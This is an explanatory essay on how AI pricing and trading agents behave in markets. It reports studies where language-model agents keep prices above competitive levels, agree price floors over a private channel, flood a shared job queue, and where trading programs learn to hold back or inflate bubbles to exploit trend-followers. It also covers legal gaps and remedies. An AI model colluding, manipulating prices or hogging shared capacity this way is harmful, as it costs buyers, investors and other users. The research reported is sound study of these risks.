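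The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and three fellow economists inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. The increase was 28% in the study's first version, from 2020. The study can't show what the software was doing.

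### Language models that set prices

A shop could use a language model to set its prices without first training it on that market. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the market that Calvano's team had used, in runs of 300 rounds. Each round, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that its rival was also a program.

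Fish and colleagues tested pricing agents with two prompts, running each 21 times, and the agents set prices above the competitive level under both. The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it led to profits close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that undercutting usually increases sales. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without considering competition law.

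Concern about price wars explains part of the result. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 on a product that costs 1 to make. The effect is small, but the sentence caused it, because nothing else had changed. The latest version of the study finds the same overall pattern with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, so the original result was not limited to an old model. The pattern also holds when demand fluctuates or the two sellers use different pricing agents.

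This simulated market is more like two petrol stations at a remote junction than an online marketplace. The sellers' costs never change, no new seller can enter, and buyers don't search or bargain. Companies are nevertheless starting to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues cite Delta and Virgin Atlantic, though airlines face far less stable demand than the simulated sellers.

Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026 had three to eight agents acting as sellers, all with the same wholesale cost of 10. In some runs the agents had a private channel. One agent opened by warning that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Talking let them agree on a price without guessing what the others would accept.

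Without the private channel, the agents matched prices through the public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching is weaker evidence than an agreed price floor, because identical sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price. Few companies would knowingly give their pricing agent a private channel to a competitor's agent, but agents that buy surplus stock from rival shops, for instance, would have one anyway.

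### When collusion breaks down

Real competitors are unlikely to run identical agents with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion survives such differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient agents, told to use a discount factor of 0.95, settled at a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one of the two considered only the current round, prices settled 10% above the competitive price.

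Hiding information had a larger effect. When one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, prices settled only 7% above the competitive level. In theory, collusion is harder to sustain when sellers are less likely to notice a price cut. If a seller notices a cut only with probability ρ, two sellers of an identical product can sustain collusion only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + ρ). A seller whose rival notices every cut needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, but one whose rival notices a quarter of them needs at least 0.8. In the experiment, the agent that could see the other's prices undercut its rival slightly.

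With a language model paired against a Q-learning program, prices never stabilized and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing the model with a version less than half its size made little difference, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. However, these percentages all use a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct only for two sellers. Adding sellers increases competition and lowers that price. The table below recalculates the comparison using the experiment's demand formula.

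| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Excess over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

With three agents, the price reached the full monopoly level of 2.00, although the agents may have settled there because it is a round number. Four agents did much worse, but their buyers still paid 23% more than under competition. Five agents never reached a stable price, and 1.51 is the lowest price any of them charged in the final round. Collusion therefore weakened with four or more sellers, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

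The results were less reassuring still in a check with a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, where two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Making one agent impatient lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered it to 2.09. Both differences weakened collusion, as Keppo and colleagues conclude, but prices stayed above the monopoly level. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact figures may change with more data.

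### Who leads and who profits

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied which company's model set the prices. Four sellers set prices over 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times and measured the sellers' profit on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level).

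Markets of four Claude agents scored 79%, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents scored −15% because their average price, 2.62, was so high that many customers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini runs, all the agents also priced too high, opening at 3.00 and staying there, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. They were mistaken, because any of them would have earned more by charging less. The high prices also left buyers worse off than a well-run cartel would have.

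By Lee's figures, when four sellers successfully collude to raise the price from the competitive level to the monopoly level, buyers lose 0.66 a round and the sellers gain 0.48. The difference of 0.18 goes to no one, because some buyers go without.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 92%, higher than either model scored among its own copies. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents scored 73%, compared with an average of 48% for the two models in separate markets. But with one agent from each company, the score fell to 2%. The differences between particular combinations are uncertain, because most are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results still cast doubt on the idea that buyers are safe as long as competitors use different models.

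Lee traces much of this pattern to opening prices. Gemini agents always started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting, so prices tended to settle at a higher level in markets with Gemini. The agent that held the price up didn't profit most from it. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek's sellers scored 87% and Gemini's 59%.

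This behaviour does not fit the theory of punishment well. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. Prices stayed high largely because the agents had stopped responding. A competitor that noticed this could have kept taking their customers, so this collusion might not last long against a seller determined to win. Better models might also behave differently, since they could be quicker to retaliate or to exploit a passive rival.

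### The same model, competitive or not

Collusion depends on how a company sets up its agent as well as on which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Sellers offered identical products and every buyer chose the cheapest, as in the kettle example, so competition should have been at its strongest.

In one set-up, the agent read the full record of its own and its rival's prices before choosing a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high, and buyers got only 15% of the surplus. In another, the agent saw only a summary of its own results and chose a price range every 25 or 50 rounds, and software picked prices at random from that range. With two of these agents, prices fell close to cost and buyers got 95% of the surplus.

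Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time, in a market where the products differed slightly. Asking the agent for a range of prices instead of a single one made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess price roughly in half, and so did summarising the history. The information the agent received therefore mattered more than the form of its answer. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied a lot between them.

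The set-up that kept prices low is also cheaper to run because it calls the model far less often, and sellers of low-value goods may choose it for the savings alone. They could also profit from it. Against four older kinds of learning program, an agent that updated every 25 rounds took 71–72% of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. Buyers kept 72–84% of the surplus in those markets. A shop can therefore have good reason to adopt an AI pricing agent even if the agent never raises prices.

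When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two set-ups, the results were less clear-cut. In one run, the agent with the full record held its price at the maximum the market allowed. The other agent matched that price most of the time, went slightly lower in a third of the final rounds, and earned 66% of the profit. In another run, the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, but it learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and followed the first agent upwards. Prices cycled, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.36 late in the run; competition would have brought them to about 0.13 or less. Hiding prices helped buyers in that case but didn't restore competition. These were single runs, so they show only that such patterns can happen.

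None of these experiments includes changing costs, new competitors or buyers with agents of their own. Changing costs would make collusion harder, because a seller can't easily tell whether a rival that cuts its price is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier. Buyers' agents that compare many quotes would make undercutting more rewarding, since a lower price would win more customers at once. But these agents need prices that are easy to read, and sellers' agents can read the same prices to spot a cut. The experiments are good evidence that agents can keep prices high without instructions to do so, but they can't be used to estimate how much more people will pay in actual shops.

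### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient GPT-5-mini agents given this instruction charged 1.04, barely above cost, instead of 2.31. But a company makes almost no money at that price, so it will soon want to delete the instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

The instruction also failed in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which compared a written ban in the prompt with published rules that carried penalties. The market had two firms and two products. The firms competed by choosing how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price fell as total output rose, a setup called Cournot competition. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it, so that each mostly makes a different product.

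A program monitored the firms' output and market shares for signs that they were dividing the market. Following a fixed sequence in the published rules, it issued a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension. A firm that changed its behaviour could return to good standing. Each agent received a notice of its standing every round, but the program never altered an agent's decision.

A penalty for collusion deters a firm that cares only about profit if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of triggering the penalty, S is its cost to the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and has a one-in-four chance of triggering the penalty, the penalty has to cost the firm at least $4,000.

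Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with the published rules and penalties. Banning collusion in the prompt produced no reliable improvement. These percentages are based on how far the firms divided the market compared with competing firms that had the same costs, so they don't show how much buyers saved. On average, the firms still divided the market somewhat more than competitors would.

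Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a warning, a penalty and a new competitor as ways to reduce collusion in the market that Fish and colleagues used. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that had led to the highest prices, they charged 1.73 on average, 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced that figure to 24%.

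The penalty reduced it to 8%. It cut an agent's profit according to how much and for how long the agent had overcharged. Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty, and their notes contain no clear sign that they worked it out. They only saw that high prices earned less than before. The penalty may be useful in practice because it doesn't depend on an agent understanding or respecting a rule.

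Of the three remedies, adding a third seller worked best. This seller set its price at random around the old competitive level of 1.47, but the two agents ended up charging 1.33, below the 1.38 expected under competition with such a rival. Part of that drop comes simply from having one more competitor. Someone would also have to run the third business, which is a much bigger intervention than a fine. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because there were only seven runs per condition.

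Both kinds of penalty would be hard to apply in a real market because they depend on knowing what would happen under competition. Garra's formula uses the competitive price, and the monitor in the Cournot market compares firms with a calculated competitive outcome. The researchers could calculate these because they had set the demand and costs themselves. A regulator looking at kettle prices would have to estimate them, and a company fined on the basis of an estimate would have good reason to dispute the fine.

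Keppo and colleagues cite research on Q-learning programs which found that a marketplace platform can destabilise collusion by steering customers towards cheaper sellers. The platform can see who is cheapest without knowing anyone's costs. However, it may not want to steer customers this way if it earns a percentage of each sale.

### Why tacit collusion escapes competition law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so courts look for an agreement. Sellers that watch one another and independently keep their prices high don't break this rule. A practical reason for this gap is that a court can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price displayed across the road, though it can order two stations to stop exchanging messages.

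The gap mattered less when collusion usually required people to talk, because such talks are illegal and often leave evidence. If agents can reach the same prices by watching each other, buyers are harmed without anyone breaking the law. Intent is also a problem, as Ghaemi points out in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, because the people who deployed the agents may have asked only for profit. The private messages in Anthropic's game would give a court much more evidence, but the court would still have to decide whether a promise between two programs counts as an agreement between companies that knew nothing about it.

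American cases have mostly concerned competitors that share a pricing service. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords were pooling confidential data through the software. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, and may train its models on their non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old.

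Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiment supports this approach, because prices fell when one agent couldn't see the other's. The support is indirect, because their agents lacked price history that a shop could collect by visiting its competitor, while RealPage's software drew on confidential leases. The settlement also doesn't restrict agents that read public listings, which were enough for the agents in Anthropic's game to match prices.

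Using the same pricing software as a competitor isn't illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that competing Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade merely by each licensing the same software. Some states have responded with their own laws. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case. It covers algorithms that use competitors' data, whether or not the data are confidential, so two shops that run the same commercial model might fall within the definition, but anyone bringing a case would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. New York has gone further for housing. Since December 2025 it has barred landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that pools information from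 several landlords.

The European Union's main rule on collusion, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Concerted practices are a looser form of coordination, but they still require some contact between the companies. The EU's Court of Justice has long accepted that a company may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2023, a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. Two companies would therefore probably be liable if their agents explicitly agreed on a price floor, even if neither company had asked for it, but probably not if the agents silently matched prices.

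Even slight contact between competitors can be enough to establish collusion. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting. By the same reasoning, a company might be at risk if its agent received a competitor's offer to hold prices and did not refuse it.

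A law could hold companies responsible for the prices their agents charge without requiring an agreement between them, but lawmakers would then have to decide which companies to pursue. In Lee's markets, a rule against the seller that led prices upwards would have applied to the company Gemini sold for, though only GPT's company gained less from the collusion. If the rule instead targeted the company that gained most, it would have applied to DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek had charged less than its rivals.

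Regulators could also test pricing agents before companies use them. Bichler and colleagues warn that testing a model under one prompt, in one market or against one opponent would not be enough, because the same model can compete in one set-up and keep prices high in another. Regulators would have to test the whole system as the company intends to run it, including which prices the agent sees and how often it changes its own, and test it against several kinds of competitor.

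## Similar agents, congestion and market instability

A pricing agent that passes every test can still do harm if thousands of companies use it at once. Copies of the same agent tend to make the same choices even without colluding, so they may all make the same mistake on the same day, or all rush for something that only a few of them can have.

### The same error rate, a different risk

Correlated behaviour is the tendency of agents with the same model, prompt or data to make the same choice, and the same mistake, at the same time. Suppose 100 pharmacies in a city each have an agent that reorders medicines, and each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, one pharmacy a day runs short on average, and its customers can go to another. The chance that half of the pharmacies run short on the same day is less than 1 in 10⁷¹. But if all the agents run on one model and fail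 together, for example by misreading the same supplier's notice, all 100 pharmacies run short on the same 1% of days, or three to four days a year.

The average is one failure a day in both cases, but the number varies much more when the agents fail together. For n agents that each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average, is about 1 for the pharmacies when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 3.3. More agents don't solve the problem either. With a correlation of 0.1, the share of agents that fail has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points however many there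 are, whereas with independent agents it would shrink towards zero.

Correlation adds no harm on average if each failure does the same damage regardless of how many others happen at the same time. Correlation matters when people rely on a substitute, as the pharmacies' customers do. A pharmacy that chooses the most popular agent still runs short on only 1% of days, so it has little reason to pay more for a different one. The extra risk falls mostly on patients, who cannot get their medicine elsewhere when the other pharmacies run short too.

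### How alike copies of a model are

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 include several examples of agents making the same choice when many were available. In an early version of the test in which agents built a fantasy game, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having picked the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

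Agents sometimes made the same choices even when they could communicate. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

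Anthropic expects agents in the world to differ more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all run on its Claude models. For instance, the 28 models that chose between New York hotels placed very different values on a good review. But Anthropic also expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. An agent that plans weddings and one that buys steel will rarely make the same decision, but both might react in the same way if their bank got into trouble. Agents' decisions could therefore be much more correlated in an emergency than data from ordinary days would suggest.

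### Congestion

Similar choices do the most damage when agents compete for something limited. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of computing jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Each agent has reason to send requests more often, because an agent that sends one request a second will lose its place to one that sends 30. When they all do this, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra requests. Economists call this congestion, and it is an externality because each user slows down the others without compensating them. People cause congestion too, but the effort involved normally limits how much, since nobody reloads a web page 30 times a second by hand.

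The same thing is likely to happen with job applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 vacancies and employers choose at random among the applicants. If each person sends 5 applications, each vacancy attracts 50, so each application has a 2% chance of success and each person has about a 10% chance of getting at least one offer. If one applicant's agent sends 50 applications while everyone else sends 5, that applicant's chance rises to 64%. But if everyone sends 50, each vacancy attracts 500 and everyone's chance is about 10% again, because there are still only 100 jobs. An employer that spends two minutes on each application then needs almost 17 hours to read them instead of 100 minutes.

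The applicants are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their extra applications burden employers, who are third parties to it. The example overstates the harm in one respect by assuming that employers choose at random. Real agents might find suitable vacancies that their principals would have missed, so some of the extra applications could lead to better matches.

Shahidi and colleagues cite a field study by Wiles and others in which algorithmic help with application essays significantly increased applicants' hiring rates. Total employment may not have risen, since applicants with help may have taken jobs from those without it. Citing Wiles and Horton (2025), Shahidi and colleagues also warn that AI-written cover letters may flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate.

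Employers can respond by having agents read the applications, but this brings back the problem of correlated mistakes. Suppose each screening agent wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If five employers use different agents whose mistakes are independent, only about 1 good applicant in 3,000 gets rejected by all five. If all five use the same agent, it may reject the same 20% every time, and applying to more of these employers wouldn't help those people.

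### Fees, caps and costly signals

The standard remedy for an externality is to charge people for the harm they do to others. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. They also suggest that social networks might charge for each post.

The right fee for job applications is harder to find. At $30 an hour, reading an application for two minutes costs an employer $1. But if a job is worth $1,000 to an applicant, even an application with a 1-in-500 chance is worth $2, so a $1 fee wouldn't stop people from sending 50. An applicant's extra chance comes mainly at the expense of other applicants, and the $1 fee doesn't cover that harm. To keep applications at 50 per vacancy, the fee would have to be about $20, which is what a 1-in-50 chance is worth. Applicants would then pay $100,000 for 100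 jobs worth $100,000 in total. Whoever collected the fees would take the whole gain unless it paid the money back, and people without savings would be the first to stop applying.

A cap of five applications per person also limits each vacancy to 50 applications, without charging anyone. But it sets the same limit for someone suited to twenty of the jobs as for someone suited to two, and it fails if people can open several accounts.

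Another option is to restore the information that effort used to provide. Shahidi and colleagues point out that posts and applications are valuable partly as signals, and they expect platforms to adopt rules that again require people to give something up to send those signals. A job site could let people apply as often as they like but give each person two "first choice" marks a month. An employer that received 500 applications could start with the ten or twenty marked ones. An applicant who uses a mark on one job can't use it on another, so the mark shows real interest. It also costs a poor applicant no more money than a rich one.

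For the computing queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but warns that this depends on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A simpler fix might be for the system to number the jobs and run them in order. An agent would then gain nothing by asking again, whether or not it wanted to cooperate.

### A town where almost nobody changed a price

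Similar agents can also cause trouble when they all fail to do the same thing. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a tourist area in the Nepalese city of Pokhara, with 100 agents and 762 places of business. The agents worked, shopped and talked to each other, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. Regmi and colleagues compared two-week runs in which one tourist arrived every two hours with runs in which six arrived every hour.

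| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 times |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 times |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | no significant difference |

With many tourists, 458 businesses made sales instead of 304, and their average revenue was about three times as high. Less than 1% of the extra revenue went into wages and the owners kept the rest, so wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue.

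In a real town, a crowded café might raise its prices or offer better pay to attract staff, and other cafés might have to follow. One owner has to act first, and hardly any did in these runs. The agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times in a run, out of about 28,000 tool calls.

The agents also spent very little of the money given to them directly. In a separate test, 20 agents chosen at random received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, and that spending becomes income for other people.

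These habits seem to depend heavily on the model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one small open model with another, every outcome they measured changed, and the median agent's wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although that test had only six matched pairs of runs. Switching a town to a new model might therefore change how its economy works, even if nobody intended that.

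The town also had a jam like the one in the computing queue. The software limited how many conversations an agent could join, so about 97% of invitations to talk failed. In one run, agents received 3,894 error messages explaining the limit but kept sending invitations.

The simulation is a weak forecast of real wages. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they partly built the fixed prices into the design, and they didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. The problem would be much less worrying if a line in the prompt fixed it, but any owner can forget to include that line, and if a popular agent's default prompt leaves it out, thousands of owners will omit it at once.

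### Trading programs that learn to hold back

In financial markets, similar behaviour can spread especially fast, because every sale can lower the price that other investors see. Traders have used algorithms for years. Most of these follow instructions, but newer programs can work out their own strategies by trial and error.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading programs acted as speculators with early information about what an asset was worth. The programs used Q-learning, the method used in earlier experiments on price collusion between sellers. Speculators earn more if they all trade less heavily on their information, because the price then adjusts more slowly. The programs learned to do this without communicating.

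Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs reached this outcome in two ways, depending on the amount of random trading. When there was little, the price revealed whether one of them was trading too heavily. The programs learned that if the price crossed a certain threshold, the others would start trading aggressively and all of their profits would fall. Goldstein calls this "artificial intelligence".

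When there was a lot of random trading, the programs held back because of a learning error. When an aggressive strategy lost money through bad luck, they gave up on it too soon. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". The behaviour is correlated, since profits are high only because all the programs make the same mistake. With a moderate amount of random trading, neither mechanism worked and the programs competed.

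Other investors lose in both cases. The market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to buy or sell without moving the price, and the price is less informative about what the asset is worth.

### How to profit from people who follow trends

The Q-learning programs only reacted to past results. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes speculators' programs that also plan ahead, and these learned something more harmful. Their victims are trend-followers, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. With invented numbers, the scheme works like this:

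1. Good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $104, and a few large speculators learn of it first.
2. They all keep buying after the price passes $104, and push it to $108.
3. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $115.
4. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to $104.

A trend-follower who buys at $115 and sells at $104 loses $11 a share. The speculators gain at the expense of such investors, some of whom may be savers who don't know that their fund follows trends. Investors who bet against overpriced shares could normally stop this, but in Dou's model they have limited means. The scheme also works in reverse, with speculators driving a price too low.

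Dou gives two reasons why such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $115, each speculator would do better to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that didn't do its part. The programs overcame both problems with a more complicated version of the price thresholds in the earlier study, again without communicating. They settled on this strategy when trend-following was strong, so the danger depends on other investors' behavior as well as on the programs.

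Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is a fair point about the programs, but the other investors were simulated too. A real market has many more speculators, who use different programs and can enter when they see easy profits. Goldstein also says that there are no data on which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't yet look for the pattern in real prices. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) adds that people may keep an advantage over trading programs in many cases, because they can have sources of information that the programs lack.

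Language models can also produce bubbles, apparently without needing a joint strategy. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents traded an asset with a true value of 14 in a simulated auction. The study scored their written reasoning on 20 features and compared periods when the price was above 14 with other periods. During bubbles, the reasoning showed more signs of chasing rising prices and of deliberate speculation. The agents often identified the price as too high and bet that they could sell before it fell, which can't work for all of them. Many people have made the same bet in real bubbles.

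### When everyone sells at once

When a price falls, agents may respond by selling, which lowers it further. Suppose that for every 1% the price falls, agents sell enough to lower it by another k%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to (1 + k + k² + …)%, which equals 1/(1 − k)% if k is less than 1. The total fall is 1.25% if k is 0.2 and 5% if k is 0.8. k is larger when more agents respond to a fall by selling and fewer respond by buying.

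Borrowing also increases k. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $20 of savings and $80 of borrowed money loses half of the savings if prices fall by 10%. The lender may then demand repayment, which forces the investor to sell regardless of how an agent values the shares.

A run on an investment fund works similarly. If a fund has to sell assets quickly to pay investors who leave, those who stay bear the loss, so it can be wise to leave just because others might. In a study described in an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), researchers put AI investors in this position and measured how many left early when the fund was sound. Q-learning programs coordinated well in general but left too readily when there was a risk of default. Language models understood the situation but had differing beliefs about it, so they coordinated less well and were less predictable.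 Agents built on language models therefore won't necessarily all run at once, but it may be hard to predict when they will.

### What financial authorities have said

Regulators have warned about correlated behaviour for some time. In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed market correlations among the main weaknesses that AI might create. In October 2025, it published a follow-up report on how authorities could monitor the use of AI.

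In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed safeguards for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB warned that shared models and data, and reliance on a few suppliers, could push institutions to act alike and make a downturn worse. In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey again raised the risks of the most advanced AI models in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the letter discussed these risks together with growing borrowing in financial markets. Borrowing can add to the danger because a shared mistake can force indebted firms to sell assets.

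*AI and Systemic Risk* (Naked Capitalism, 2025), a republished column by economists who wrote a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, also discusses externalities. The concept is useful here because a bank that picks the same model as its rivals bears only part of the added risk.

Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier raised a different concern at the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole in August 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. This would put a central bank that relies on hints to guide investors at a disadvantage. Brunnermeier recommends simpler central bank rules, less deliberate vagueness, and separate markets that keep a human fallback, so that people could still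 trade in one market if agents brought another to a halt.

These are warnings about possible events rather than measurements of past ones. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service. Correlated mistakes in those jobs would be serious, for instance if many banks blocked the same honest customers, but they wouldn't directly cause a market crash.

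### Diverse models and circuit breakers

The main reason for optimism is that even a little diversity greatly reduces the risk of widespread failure. Suppose the 100 pharmacies divide evenly among five models that each fail on 1% of days, independently of each other. At least half of the pharmacies run short only if three or more models fail on the same day. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 when all the pharmacies use the same model.

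But this only works if the models fail independently and have similar numbers of users. If one failure in ten comes from something that affects all five models, such as a false news report or a common data source, all 100 pharmacies run short on about 1 day in 1,000. Adding more models wouldn't lower that figure, and it wouldn't help much if most people chose the same one. Meta's Muse, for example, already places more than half of the few retail orders that come from AI agents.

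Different models can also follow the same rule. If every investor tells an agent to sell when losses reach 10%, the agents will sell together, whichever companies built them. Diversity among models is much better at preventing mistakes in judgement than at preventing sales that instructions or lenders require. It also isn't a dependable defence against collusion, since mixing models didn't reliably lower prices in the experiments with sellers.

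Circuit breakers are rules that pause trading when prices move too far too fast. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, unless the fall comes late in the session. A pause lowers k by giving people time to check whether the news is true and to look for bargains. A pause would probably work well against a crash that starts with a mistake, because people can correct it before trading resumes.

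A pause helps less when agents have a lasting reason to sell. An agent with a 10% loss limit will still have reason to sell 15 minutes later, and so will an investor whose lender wants the money back. Some may sell before a pause to avoid getting stuck. A circuit breaker that responds only to sudden falls also does nothing while speculators slowly push a price up, though it could interrupt the crash that follows.

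Companies that supply agents could make copies of the same model behave less alike, for instance by having each wait for a random time before it acts. These delays would do almost no harm when agents share job queues or software branches. But in a falling market, an agent that waits will often get a worse price, so its principal has good reason to choose one that doesn't. Suppliers are unlikely to add delays to agents that sell assets unless a regulator or an exchange requires all suppliers to do so.

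Regulators could measure the problem by giving the same bad news to agents from every large supplier, set up as customers actually use them, and counting how many try to sell and how many try to buy. The market can probably cope if 30% sell and 20% buy, but if 90% sell, it matters little how many different models the agents run on.

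## Conventions and group judgement among agents

Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. Agents can also come to act alike by adjusting to one another. Sometimes this produces a convention, a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, which saves them all trouble. But when a group is answering a question and most of its members are wrong, following others spreads the mistake.

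### The naming game

The standard experiment on how conventions form is called the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents that shared one language model. It works like this:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten, without seeing the other's choice.
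3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's next prompt includes a record of its last five meetings, with both letters and the points.
5. The software picks another pair.

The prompt mentions only one partner, so agents can't learn from it that a group exists, and they get no reward for agreement across the whole group.

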